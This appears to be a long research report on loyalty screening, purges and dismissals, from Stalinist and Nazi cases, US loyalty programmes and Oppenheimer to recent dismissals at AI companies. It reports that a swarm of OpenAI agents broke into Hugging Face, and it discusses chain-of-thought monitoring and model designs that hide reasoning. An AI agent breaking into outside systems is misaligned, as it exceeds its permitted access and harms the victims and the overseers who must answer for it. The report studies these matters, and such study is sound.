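
As Zakharov's model would predict, the regime needed only officers with few other prospects, whether or not they admired it. Scharpf and Glässel show who joined but not how well those officers did the job. Still, the regime murdered thousands of people during those years, so mediocre agents were evidently good enough for its purposes.

An AI company's leadership could look for loyal staff among employees who have repeatedly missed promotion. These employees might be capable of running a finished system to monitor the leadership's critics, but they are much less likely to be able to train a better system than a rival's.

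Fear can also produce obedience but reduce initiative. Arturas Rozenas, Roya Talibova and Yuri Zhukov (2024) conclude in *Fighting for Tyranny* that Stalin's pre-war repression had both effects on Red Army soldiers. They used personnel records from the Second World War to compare soldiers from places that had suffered heavily under the repression with soldiers from places that had suffered less. Those from heavily repressed places were less likely to flee and more likely to fight until they died, but they received fewer decorations for bravery.

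The two groups of soldiers may have differed in other ways, because Stalin's police did not choose their victims' home towns at random. Several methods of dealing with this problem supported the same conclusion. Medals are also an imperfect measure of initiative, since a commander may have hesitated to honour a man from a district with a bad political reputation. Still, the pattern should worry anyone who wants to run a research group by intimidation, because a researcher who only does as he is told is much less useful than a soldier who stays in his trench without thinking for himself.

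*Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars* (Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt, 2011) compared the armies of opposing sides in wars between 1967 and 1999. The more a country had coup-proofed its army relative to its enemy, the worse its army tended to fight. This is weaker evidence of cause than the studies of officials, because badly governed countries may both fear coups and fight poorly for other reasons.

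Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) partly avoids this difficulty by following the same armies over time. For much of Iraq's war with Iran, Saddam Hussein promoted officers for loyalty, restricted their training and reserved decisions for himself. After serious defeats in 1986, he relaxed these controls for the Republican Guard and some other units, which then fought far better. In April 1988 they recaptured the Faw peninsula in less than two days. Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq used chemical weapons, so better management was not the only reason for their success.

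Iraq's recovery took about two years, while German science had not recovered after forty. One likely reason is that Saddam still had able officers and could undo much of the damage by letting them do their jobs, while Germany's best mathematicians were in New York or Princeton. An AI developer could likewise restore its researchers' access after restricting it, but it might not be able to win back researchers it had dismissed.

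### When the cost would deter a leader

The direct loss from a purge depends on how productive the dismissed people were. The mathematicians whom the Nazis dismissed had produced about 2.6 times as much citation-weighted work per person before 1933 as the average professor. An AI developer that dismissed 5% of its researchers would lose about 5% of its output if they were average, and about 13% if they were as far above average as those mathematicians. These estimates exclude any effect on the dismissed researchers' collaborators.

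Staff who object to a leadership's plans could well be more capable than average, since capable researchers have more job offers and better judgement. A leader can reduce the loss of talent by removing only the critics who are easy to replace, but this leaves in place the critics whose refusal would hurt the leader most.

The loss should deter a developer more when it has close competitors. A developer with a small lead could lose it if its research output fell by 13%, and the people it dismissed might join the company that overtakes it. A developer far ahead of everyone else, or a state project without domestic rivals, could accept the same loss.

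The harm also depends on the kind of work. The dismissed scientists in Waldinger's study were doing original research, while the Argentine officers were not. If an executive's plan depends on training a new model, he needs people who will tell him when a training run is going wrong. If the model already exists, he may need only a small group to operate it. A finished product can keep running for some time with far fewer people, as Twitter did after its staff cuts.

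Much of the loss can come after the people who caused it have left office. The German students' careers lasted into the 1980s, and most of the discoveries they failed to make would have come long after the politicians responsible had gone. Xu (2019), in *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, found that countries that had more patronage governors have less capacity to raise taxes today. This link is less certain than his finding about governors' revenue at the time, because many other things have happened to those countries since independence. If the link is real, the ministers who appointed their friends did not bear most of the damage.

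Some losses are also too small for a leader to notice. Detecting the extra 1% that mismatched procurement officers cost the US government took data on about a million contracts, and an executive who surrounded himself with loyal managers would have no comparable data. He would see the projects they completed, but not the better ones that others might have proposed.

A chief executive who wants his company to lead the field for twenty years therefore has a strong reason not to select researchers for personal loyalty. That reason would be much weaker for a chief executive who needs obedience for only six months and expects AI to do the research after that.

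## United States government loyalty and clearance programmes, 1947 to 2026

In March 1947 President Harry Truman ordered loyalty checks on the civilian staff of the US executive branch, about two million people. The order concerned loyalty to the United States, not to Truman.

The programme was formally mostly security vetting, and it responded to a real danger, since several cases of Soviet espionage involving federal workers had come to light after the war. But Handler (2026), in *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*, argues that much of the pressure for it came from Republicans in Congress, who had just won a majority and distrusted officials appointed under Democratic presidents since 1933. Senator Alexander Wiley complained of "men of leftist thinking" in government. Storrs (2015), in *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare*, points out that the search for communists began before Senator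 Joseph McCarthy became famous in 1950 and continued after him.

### How Truman's order worked

The Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835* sets out the full procedure. Investigators first looked up each applicant in the records of the FBI, military intelligence, the local police and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and consulted schools and former employers. Departments sent the names of existing staff to the FBI, which checked them against its own records. If an applicant's check turned up anything "derogatory", a full field investigation followed, in which agents could question neighbours and colleagues. For existing staff, the head of the department decided how much further to investigate.

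Officials could count six kinds of conduct as evidence of disloyalty. Five were fairly specific: spying or sabotage, treason, advocating violent revolution, leaking confidential information, and serving another government's interests. The sixth, which caused most of the controversy, was membership of, or "sympathetic association" with, any group that the attorney general had listed as subversive.

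An accused employee received written charges, as specific as the department thought security allowed. He could reply in writing and then appear before a board of at least three people from his own department, with a lawyer and witnesses. But the FBI could withhold the names of confidential informants, so he might never learn who had accused him. The department could suspend him while his case was pending. If he lost, he could appeal to the head of the department and then to a new Loyalty Review Board, which could only advise.

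The test was whether, on all the evidence, there were reasonable grounds to believe that the employee was disloyal. At the Board's first meeting, its chairman, Seth Richardson, took this to mean that employees must prove their loyalty beyond a reasonable doubt. A colleague objected that the drafters had meant to make dismissal harder than it had been during the war, and Richardson agreed. The Board decided that the evidence of disloyalty had to outweigh the evidence of loyalty. It also told departments to judge only present loyalty and not to treat membership of a listed group as enough to prove disloyalty.

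These limits did not protect everyone. The Week's *Removing 'the enemy within'* describes how the Veterans Administration dismissed James Kutcher, who had lost both legs in the Second World War, for belonging to a small socialist party hostile to Stalin. Bertha Lomax lost her job at the Government Printing Office for belonging to the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.

*Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) then lowered the standard for dismissal to a "reasonable doubt" about loyalty. For example, if a board thought there was a 20% chance that an employee was disloyal, he would keep his job under the Board's reading of the 1947 test but probably lose it under the 1951 test.

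The State Department cleared John Service, a diplomat, but the Loyalty Review Board found reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and he had lost his job by the end of 1951. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 1957 because the department had broken its own procedures and the Board had exceeded its powers.

### How Eisenhower's order changed it

*Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) replaced the loyalty test with a broader one. It required each department head to make sure that employing a person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". A loyal employee could still fail for reasons such as drinking too much or seeming open to blackmail.

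Some of this was sensible security vetting. The depth of an investigation depended on how much harm someone in that job could do, and the most sensitive posts required a full field investigation. But the order also listed dishonesty, mental illness, "immoral" conduct and "sexual perversion", and officials used it to remove large numbers of gay employees. It also covered any behaviour tending to show that a person was not reliable or trustworthy, which was broad enough for a manager to use against a critic.

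Employees also lost their outside appeal, because Eisenhower closed the Loyalty Review Board to new cases. A department head could suspend someone immediately and then dismiss him. A 1950 law entitled permanent staff to a statement of the charges and a hearing within the department, but the department head made the final decision. Eisenhower also told departments to re-examine people they had fully investigated under Truman if the earlier decision had used a weaker standard. An employee who had been cleared in 1948 could therefore face the same accusations in 1953.

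### How many people lost their jobs

Estimates of how many people were screened and dismissed differ because some cover only Truman's programme and others include Eisenhower's. The Truman Library's *Truman’s Loyalty Program* quotes an estimate that over five million workers were screened between 1947 and 1956, of whom about 2,700 were dismissed and 12,000 resigned. For Truman's programme alone, Portside gives 4.76 million background checks, 26,236 FBI investigations, 560 dismissals, and 6,828 people who resigned or withdrew their applications. Some accounts put the number dismissed as low as about 300.

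The Civil Service Commission, which managed federal staff, later reported a much larger figure: 8,008 "security risks" had left federal employment, almost three-quarters of them (5,912) for reasons unrelated to loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*. The total probably includes people who resigned with something unfavourable in their files. The high total suited an administration that wanted to look tough on communism.

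On Portside's figures, about one check in 8,500 ended in dismissal, far too few to change the character of a workforce directly. About twelve people resigned or withdrew for each one dismissed, or between four and five on the longer count. Nobody can say how many of those who left were disloyal, how many could not afford a lawyer, and how many had found a better job. But judging a loyalty screen at an AI company by dismissals alone could miss most of the people it removed.

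The programme seems to have caught no spies. Its defenders replied that it deterred them, which is possible but hard to test. Soviet agents had certainly worked in the US government, but it was mainly defectors and decrypted Soviet cables that exposed them.

### What federal employees stopped saying

*Security Measures and Freedom of Thought*, by the social psychologists Jahoda and Cook (1952), examines how the programme affected people who kept their jobs. It describes interviews, often several hours long, with about 70 professional-rank federal employees in Washington, from more than a dozen agencies, and with 15 university teachers. A mutual acquaintance introduced each interviewer so that people would feel safe enough to talk, but a few still suspected that the FBI had sent the interviewer.

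Each interview began by asking the employee to imagine a colleague, known to him to be loyal, who learns that a friendly neighbour has been accused of being a communist. The colleague also has a fairly attractive job offer outside government. The interviewer asked whether he should take the job, talk to the security officers at once, or wait. In the next stages of the story, the colleague received a letter of inquiry and was then formally charged and suspended. Later questions covered how colleagues and superiors would react if the employee himself came under suspicion, what precautions were reasonable, and whether he had changed his own behaviour.

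Many employees had become wary of discussing controversial subjects. One man recalled that his office used to argue about whether communist China should join the United Nations. He said he would not believe his ears if somebody argued in favour now. Others avoided talking about atomic energy, religion and equal rights for Black Americans. One employee took an earlier bus to work because the regular passengers on his usual bus discussed politics.

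People also changed what they read and joined. One burned his old copies of a communist magazine when he moved house. Several thought it safer to buy the left-wing weekly *The Nation* at a newsstand than to be on its subscriber list. Some left voluntary organisations that weren't on any official list, in case those organisations were added later. One person seriously suggested that a federal employee should join nothing except the Knights of Columbus and perhaps the Masons.

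No rule required most of these precautions. Employees were guessing at what might lead to an investigation, and some investigations had begun with very little evidence. In one case, a man reported a communist meeting after seeing his neighbour's guests, who were Zionists, sitting in a circle and singing in a foreign language. People told such stories to show how absurd the system had become, but their listeners also learned to be careful.

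About 60 employees passed a full investigation for each one who failed, but being investigated was itself a punishment. One woman close to retirement waited more than a year for her acquittal and became violently ill. Others paid hundreds of dollars for lawyers, or found that colleagues still distrusted them after they were cleared. Some faced the same charges again when they changed departments.

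Employees who trusted their superiors to defend them were more willing to fight an accusation, while several others said they would leave at once. Senior officials often seemed less likely to help than ordinary colleagues, because they had their department's reputation to protect. One high-ranking employee said that his department turned away applicants if there was the "vaguest doubt" that they were conservative, and told them only that the job had gone to someone else. The president had not ordered this political filter, and it gave rejected applicants nothing to appeal against.

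Some people did not give way. One man, suspended because a member of his sports team was a communist, was mainly angry, and told the loyalty board he would keep supporting causes he believed in even if communists supported them too. University teachers said they had drawn strength from colleagues in California who refused to sign an anti-communist oath. Their account fits Asch's finding that one open ally makes dissent much easier.

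Jahoda and Cook acknowledged that they could prove little. Their sample was not representative, they deliberately chose examples that illustrated the new caution, and they had no interviews from before 1947 for comparison. The employees were also reacting to congressional hearings and newspaper stories as well as to the loyalty programme. *Morale in the Federal Civil Service*, a later article about the same research, adds that apparently nobody else had been able to study the question since.

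The loyalty programmes did not assess whether employees would refuse an order. An employee who hid his magazines to avoid suspicion might still refuse to falsify a report, though he would have less idea which colleagues would join him.

### Robert Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer is probably the closest historical match to a senior AI researcher who objects to a strategic project. He had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and in October 1949 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. The committee opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly because nobody had a workable design and partly on moral grounds. President Truman overruled it in January 1950. Other scientists found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested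 it in 1952.

Oppenheimer's term on the committee ended in 1952, but he remained a consultant with a clearance. In November 1953 a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The government had known most of Borden's evidence for years. Eisenhower nevertheless ordered officials to keep secrets from Oppenheimer while they investigated, and in December the Commission suspended his clearance.

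Most of the charges concerned communist friends, relatives and donations, largely from before and during the war. He was also accused of giving security officers a false story in 1943 about a friend who had sounded him out on passing information to the Soviet Union. One charge, about his advice, accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb even after Truman's decision and of discouraging other scientists from working on it.

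A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case over nearly four weeks in April and May 1954. Its members had read FBI files that his lawyers could not see, and the FBI was listening to his conversations with those lawyers.

All three members of the board that reviewed J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954 concluded that he was loyal. Two of them still voted against restoring it, calling his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. They did not find that he had urged anyone to stay away from the project, but they thought it would have gone faster with his enthusiastic support. On that reasoning, an expert could be judged a security risk for not showing enthusiasm for a policy he had advised against.

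The Commission confirmed the decision by four votes to one in June 1954. The majority relied on Oppenheimer's associations and on what they called defects of character, chiefly his untruthfulness. They left the hydrogen bomb out of their reasons, which makes the motive hard to establish. Oppenheimer had lied to security officers, which would worry any honest vetting officer. But his superiors had known about the lie and kept him on while they needed him, and the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was a personal enemy who had wanted the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire the day after the decision, so the Commission could have ended his access by letting it lapse.

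Nearly 500 people at Los Alamos signed a protest, but they did not strike and the weapons work continued. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, testified against Oppenheimer and lost many friends. Historians have often argued that scientists learned from the case to confine their advice to technical matters. That is plausible, although some prominent physicists kept opposing weapons programmes in public.

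Oppenheimer kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research centre in Princeton, but lost his influence over nuclear policy. His lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, said in 1955 that even an employee who wins such a case is "deeply damaged for a long, long time". In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision because the process had been biased and had broken the Commission's own rules.

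This history is weak evidence that removing a dissenter helps a project succeed. The scientists had tested a hydrogen bomb more than a year before Oppenheimer lost his clearance, while he was still free to criticise it. An AI developer's leaders could still take some encouragement from the protest at Los Alamos, because it did not stop the work there.

### Federal measures since January 2025

President Donald Trump's second administration has used most of the listed tools that an AI company might use, beginning with hiring. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel policy, introduced four short essay questions for most job applicants. One asked applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and invited them to name one or two that mattered to them. OPM later said applicants could leave the answers blank.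 Unions sued in November 2025, arguing that the question was a political test.

It is probably a poor way to detect future resisters, since anyone who wants the job can write something suitable. It may have more effect on who applies. A person who strongly dislikes the president's policies might look elsewhere after reading it, much as mentioning prison life changed who answered Carnahan and McFarland's advertisement.

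For existing staff, Trump revived a first-term plan for a job category now called Schedule Policy/Career. It covers career staff who influence policy, perhaps 50,000 people or 2% of the workforce, and removes most of their rights to notice and appeal before dismissal. OPM issued the final rule in February 2026, but the president must order each group of positions into the category. Under Trump's January 2025 order, these employees need not support him personally or politically, but must carry out his administration's policies to the best of their ability, consistent with their oath to the Constitution.

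Under that wording, employees owe loyalty to an office rather than to the person who holds it. But the official who decides whether an employee has faithfully carried out a policy may be the one whose instruction she questioned. If she cannot appeal outside the agency, whether the order's promise is kept depends on that official's judgement.

Trump used security clearances against particular people from the first day of his second term, when he revoked those of John Bolton, his former national security adviser, and 49 former intelligence officials. The officials had signed a letter in 2020 saying that the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. In April 2025 he ordered that a clearance also be revoked for Chris Krebs, the former head of the government's cybersecurity agency, who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged.

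That order also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked. The company said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, but Krebs resigned within days. Trump issued similar orders against law firms that had employed or represented his opponents. Four sued and won in the trial courts in 2025, and the government appealed. Several others avoided or ended the pressure by promising free legal work. An AI developer that depended on classified contracts would have more to lose than SentinelOne, and might let go an employee the president disliked before he issued any order.

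Several agencies turned to polygraphs, mostly to find people who had spoken to journalists. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the FBI had asked some senior employees whether they had ever said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel, which is a question about loyalty to him rather than about leaks.

Polygraphs are not very good at screening employees. In 2003 the US National Research Council estimated that, in a group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies, a polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Employees who believe the test works may still keep quiet, so a leader could benefit from it even if it detects hardly anyone.

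Reuters reported in April 2025 that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had heard from administration officials that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to search staff communications for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency said it was exploring AI to improve its work, but denied using it to make personnel decisions. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and no one has publicly confirmed the monitoring. If it happened, AI removed a practical limit that Truman's programme had faced. Truman's agents had to investigate by hand, so they carried out only about 26,000 full investigations in five and a half years.

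Agencies needed no such technology to identify employees who put their names to open letters. In July 2025 the EPA put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a letter criticising its leadership, and it later dismissed some of them. The next month more than 180 current and former employees of the Federal Emergency Management Agency signed a letter warning that it was losing its ability to respond to emergencies. Most withheld their names, which suggests that federal employees already understood the danger of signing. Within about a day the agency had begun to put named signatories on leave.

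### Departures, motives and the argument over control

Far more people left the government in 2025 than all these measures could have removed directly. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, counts nearly 378,000 departures and about 127,000 hires that year, and reports that most agencies' workforces shrank by more than 10%. FedManager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number* gives OPM's figures as about 317,000 departures and 68,000 hires. Both sets of figures imply a net loss of roughly 250,000 people, so GAO probably counted some moves within government that OPM left out.

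OPM's director described 92% of the departures as voluntary. About 154,000 of those people accepted an offer of several months' pay to resign. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, which is strongly critical, describes an administration that locked staff out of their offices, pressed them to condone illegal policies and threatened to weaken their job protection. An employee who resigns in those conditions chooses to leave partly out of fear of what would happen if she stayed.

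The totals cannot show whether the administration was selecting for loyalty, because it also wanted a smaller government, and cuts on this scale would have removed many people who agreed with the president or had no opinion of him. Its motive is much clearer in the orders about Bolton and Krebs, where Trump gave written reasons that concerned what the two men had said and done in public. The hiring question is plainly about the president's policies, but without records of how managers used the answers, nobody can tell whether it changed whom they hired.

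The administration defends its approach as democratic control, arguing that voters elect a president, the Constitution gives him the executive power, and unelected career officials should not be able to block his policies by working slowly or leaking. Officials from Trump's first term complained that some career officials had done this, and dismissing a federal employee can take many months. Research by Spenkuch and colleagues gives the argument a little support, since it found that procurement officers did slightly worse work under presidents of the other party.

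Handler considers the recent measures the most ambitious attempt since McCarthyism to remake federal policy by controlling personnel. Critics like him reply that civil servants must also follow the laws Congress has passed, and that a president who can easily dismiss them can stop them from carrying out those laws. They also fear that political tests will drive out experts. In 1946, Republicans made a version of the administration's argument on behalf of Congress, when they worried that officials appointed by Democrats would ignore a new majority. The political scientist Norton Long answered in 1952 that the civil service was a democratic institution because it represented a wider range of people than any one election did.

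Both sides have a point when the order is lawful. An official who quietly obstructs a lawful policy because she voted against it is overriding the voters. This argument from democratic control does not justify an unlawful order, and it is much weaker at a private AI company, whose chief executive is not elected.

Truman's programme eventually led to stronger procedural rights for accused employees, which its supporters had not wanted. The Civil Service Commission feared that arbitrary dismissals would drive away good staff, so it gave the accused more rights than Truman's order required. Courts enforced and extended those rights, although John Service waited almost six years to win his case. Handler notes that lawyers are using the old cases again in the current litigation, much of which was still undecided when he wrote in 2026.

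## Vetting, access limits and dismissals at technology and AI companies

Truman's loyalty programme at least gave accused employees written charges and a hearing. Private employers in the United States can usually dismiss people without either, so outsiders often know only what the two sides have told reporters. This makes it hard to tell whether an AI company dismissed someone to protect its secrets or to get rid of a critic, particularly because people do try to steal those secrets.

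### The case for tighter security

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV later that year, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said some employees there had complained about weak security even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

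OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, known as a monorepo, so anyone with access could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their job. The monorepo's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the monorepo. OpenAI said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights.

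Hacktron's researchers did not work for OpenAI, so vetting would not have stopped them. Access limits would have reduced what they could see, because an intruder who takes over an employee's account can open only what that employee can. A company can therefore have good reason to limit access even if it trusts all its staff.

OpenAI also had reason to worry about insiders. In *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced on 13 October that it had charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors say that on 28 September he wrapped a recorder in toilet paper and hid it behind a television in an executive conference room, where OpenAI found it two days later. They also say camera footage shows him returning to the room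 on 5 October, according to RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, a Polish report based on the BBC's coverage. That day, security staff found a bag elsewhere in the building containing his documents and a second recorder.

According to a court filing described by Reuters, Alfozan had used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to source code or customer data. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a small site's summary of a CNBC story, reports that a judge agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. His lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing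 trade secrets or working for the Saudi government. Prosecutors objected that this assumed their investigation was over.

Whatever the verdict, this dismissal looks much more like security enforcement than loyalty screening. The accusation concerns a physical device rather than Alfozan's opinion of OpenAI's leaders, and a court can test the evidence in public. Screening staff for criticism of the leadership would probably not have caught a person who did what prosecutors describe. Asking about foreign contacts might have, but it would also cast suspicion on many innocent engineers with families abroad.

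### Closing off projects inside OpenAI

By 2025 OpenAI had introduced a form of compartmentation called "information tenting". According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, only employees formally "read in" to a project could see its material or discuss it. OpenAI also developed some sensitive projects on isolated, offline systems and installed fingerprint scanners. It tightened these measures after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI claimed had copied the behaviour of its own models. OpenAI denied that it was responding to any specific breach.

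This is hard to reconcile with the complaints that Reuters heard. Perhaps OpenAI tented only a few projects and left most of its code open to staff, or perhaps some of Reuters' sources were remembering an earlier period.

The tents frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. OpenAI has since accepted some delay. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work, according to a Reuters source.

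Like other access limits, tenting makes staff resistance harder, whether or not anyone intends it to. It also makes anyone who discloses information easier to find, since investigators can question forty people in a few days but would struggle to question four thousand.

An outsider would need to know whom a company's leaders had refused access to tell whether they were using tents to keep critics out. It would be suspicious if managers admitted enthusiastic engineers but excluded sceptical ones who needed the information just as much, or routinely excluded the people responsible for checking a model's safety. OpenAI doesn't publish its access lists, and no other company would either.

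### Former spies as investigators

The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a new market for former intelligence officers at AI companies. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, found OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia openly advertising for counter-intelligence staff, with salaries mostly between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024, and was now looking for a senior investigator with counter-intelligence skills. Anthropic's national security advisory council included a former deputy director of the CIA.

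Companies hire such people because they know how foreign agents approach employees, and ordinary managers do not. But an officer trained to notice when somebody is hiding a relationship with an outsider will also notice whistleblowers, who often hide their contacts with journalists or regulators. Whether investigators pursue whistleblowers then depends largely on what executives ask them to look for.

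Executives are also a security risk, and investigators find them much harder to control. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 amid reports of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. A former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML told Reuters that about 90% of companies completely ignore the danger of a spy compromising an executive. A specialist recruiter said that security teams "don't have a veto" over what executives do.

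A security programme meant to protect secrets should apply at least as strictly to the chief executive, who knows the most, as to a junior researcher. If a company searches its researchers' phones but exempts the people they criticise, it leaves its secrets badly protected, and loyalty screening becomes a more plausible explanation for the searches. Companies seldom say publicly whom their checks cover.

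### What the government has added

AI companies have generally had to vet their own staff, apart from those who need a security clearance. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, could change this. It told the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies by 3 October to protect advanced AI technology. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and securing data centres. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the effort as voluntary.

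The government could help a great deal with vetting. An employer can check a candidate's references but can't find out that her business partner works for a foreign intelligence service, which the government might know. However, the memorandum doesn't specify the criteria for the vetting, what the company would learn about a person, or whether she could answer an accusation. Those details would largely determine whether it worked as security vetting or as a way for officials to keep people they disliked out of private jobs.

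Other parts of the memorandum give companies a reason to want cooperative staff. It requires the government to ensure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system its forces depend on. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with some exceptions and as far as the law permits. An AI company with large defence contracts might reasonably worry about an engineer who would refuse to maintain a military system. The memorandum does not require the company to remove her, but its managers could decide to do so.

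A week after the memorandum, the government showed that it could change who worked on a company's models without vetting anyone. On 12 June 2026, an export-control letter led Anthropic to cut off its foreign staff from two of its models until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even when it happens in the United States.

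The controls divided staff by citizenship, so they were not loyalty screening in the ordinary sense. Foreign researchers lost access and American researchers kept it, whatever they thought of Anthropic's leaders. But for eighteen days the company could not have some of its staff work on those models, though no one had accused them of anything. Those staff also learned that their work depended on a government decision they could not influence, which may make some of them more cautious about annoying officials. Ruling out a purpose other than security would require the officials' internal reasons for imposing the controls and then dropping them so soon, which governments rarely publish.

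### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. It is the most disputed case so far at an AI company. The longest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Since late 2024 OpenAI has built models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve researchers' ability to do this. Its co-authors included Wang and senior people at several AI companies. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason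 for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

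Korbak was arguing for outsiders to see more. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property hidden from outsiders. Korbak said internally that METR might not get enough access. OpenAI then named him to the team working with METR. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak says he messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

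Wang had helped run the programme that assembles evidence that a model is safe. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, credits her with coining the term "pacing", which the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* made popular. She and Pachocki both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the three researchers put the eventual number of OpenAI signatories at 394, so signing it is very unlikely to have been enough to get someone dismissed.

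On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting confused. Within weeks OpenAI announced an internal inquiry into the leak. Its security investigators called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set those messages to disappear.

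About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*).

The phone checks came before OpenAI found the hidden recorder on 30 September, so the discovery cannot have prompted them. It may have affected executives' mood when they made the final decision, since The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

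### The two accounts

OpenAI gave its account in statements to reporters and in a public post on 9 October, which CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes at length. The researchers gave theirs in the letter, published a day earlier, and in posts and interviews. The table lists the main points of disagreement.

| Subject | OpenAI | The researchers |
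|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Violations of clear policies on sensitive information, which broke the company's trust | A pretext for removing people who put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |
| Confidential information | The three mishandled it more than once | They never shared any with anyone outside the company |
| Contact with outsiders | The violations went beyond the work with METR | Talking to outsiders was part of the job, and senior people knew about it |
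| The rules | Clear | OpenAI was still writing them during the Hugging Face investigation |
| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic precaution in Silicon Valley |
| An executive's email, which Wang could open | The access itself was not the problem | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

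No one appears to dispute that OpenAI was investigating a leak, that its investigators examined the phones, that at least two of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt, or that Wang could still open the executive's email. OpenAI has accused the three of mishandling information but has not said in its published statements that they gave The Information its story. All three deny doing so, and so does Greenblatt.

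OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three researchers mishandled, and they say it gave them no written explanation. It told Wang it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening the executive's email, but its spokeswoman then told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem, so it is unclear what Wang is accused of doing wrong. A rumour about a shared board-level memo also circulated inside the company, but the researchers say nobody asked them about it.

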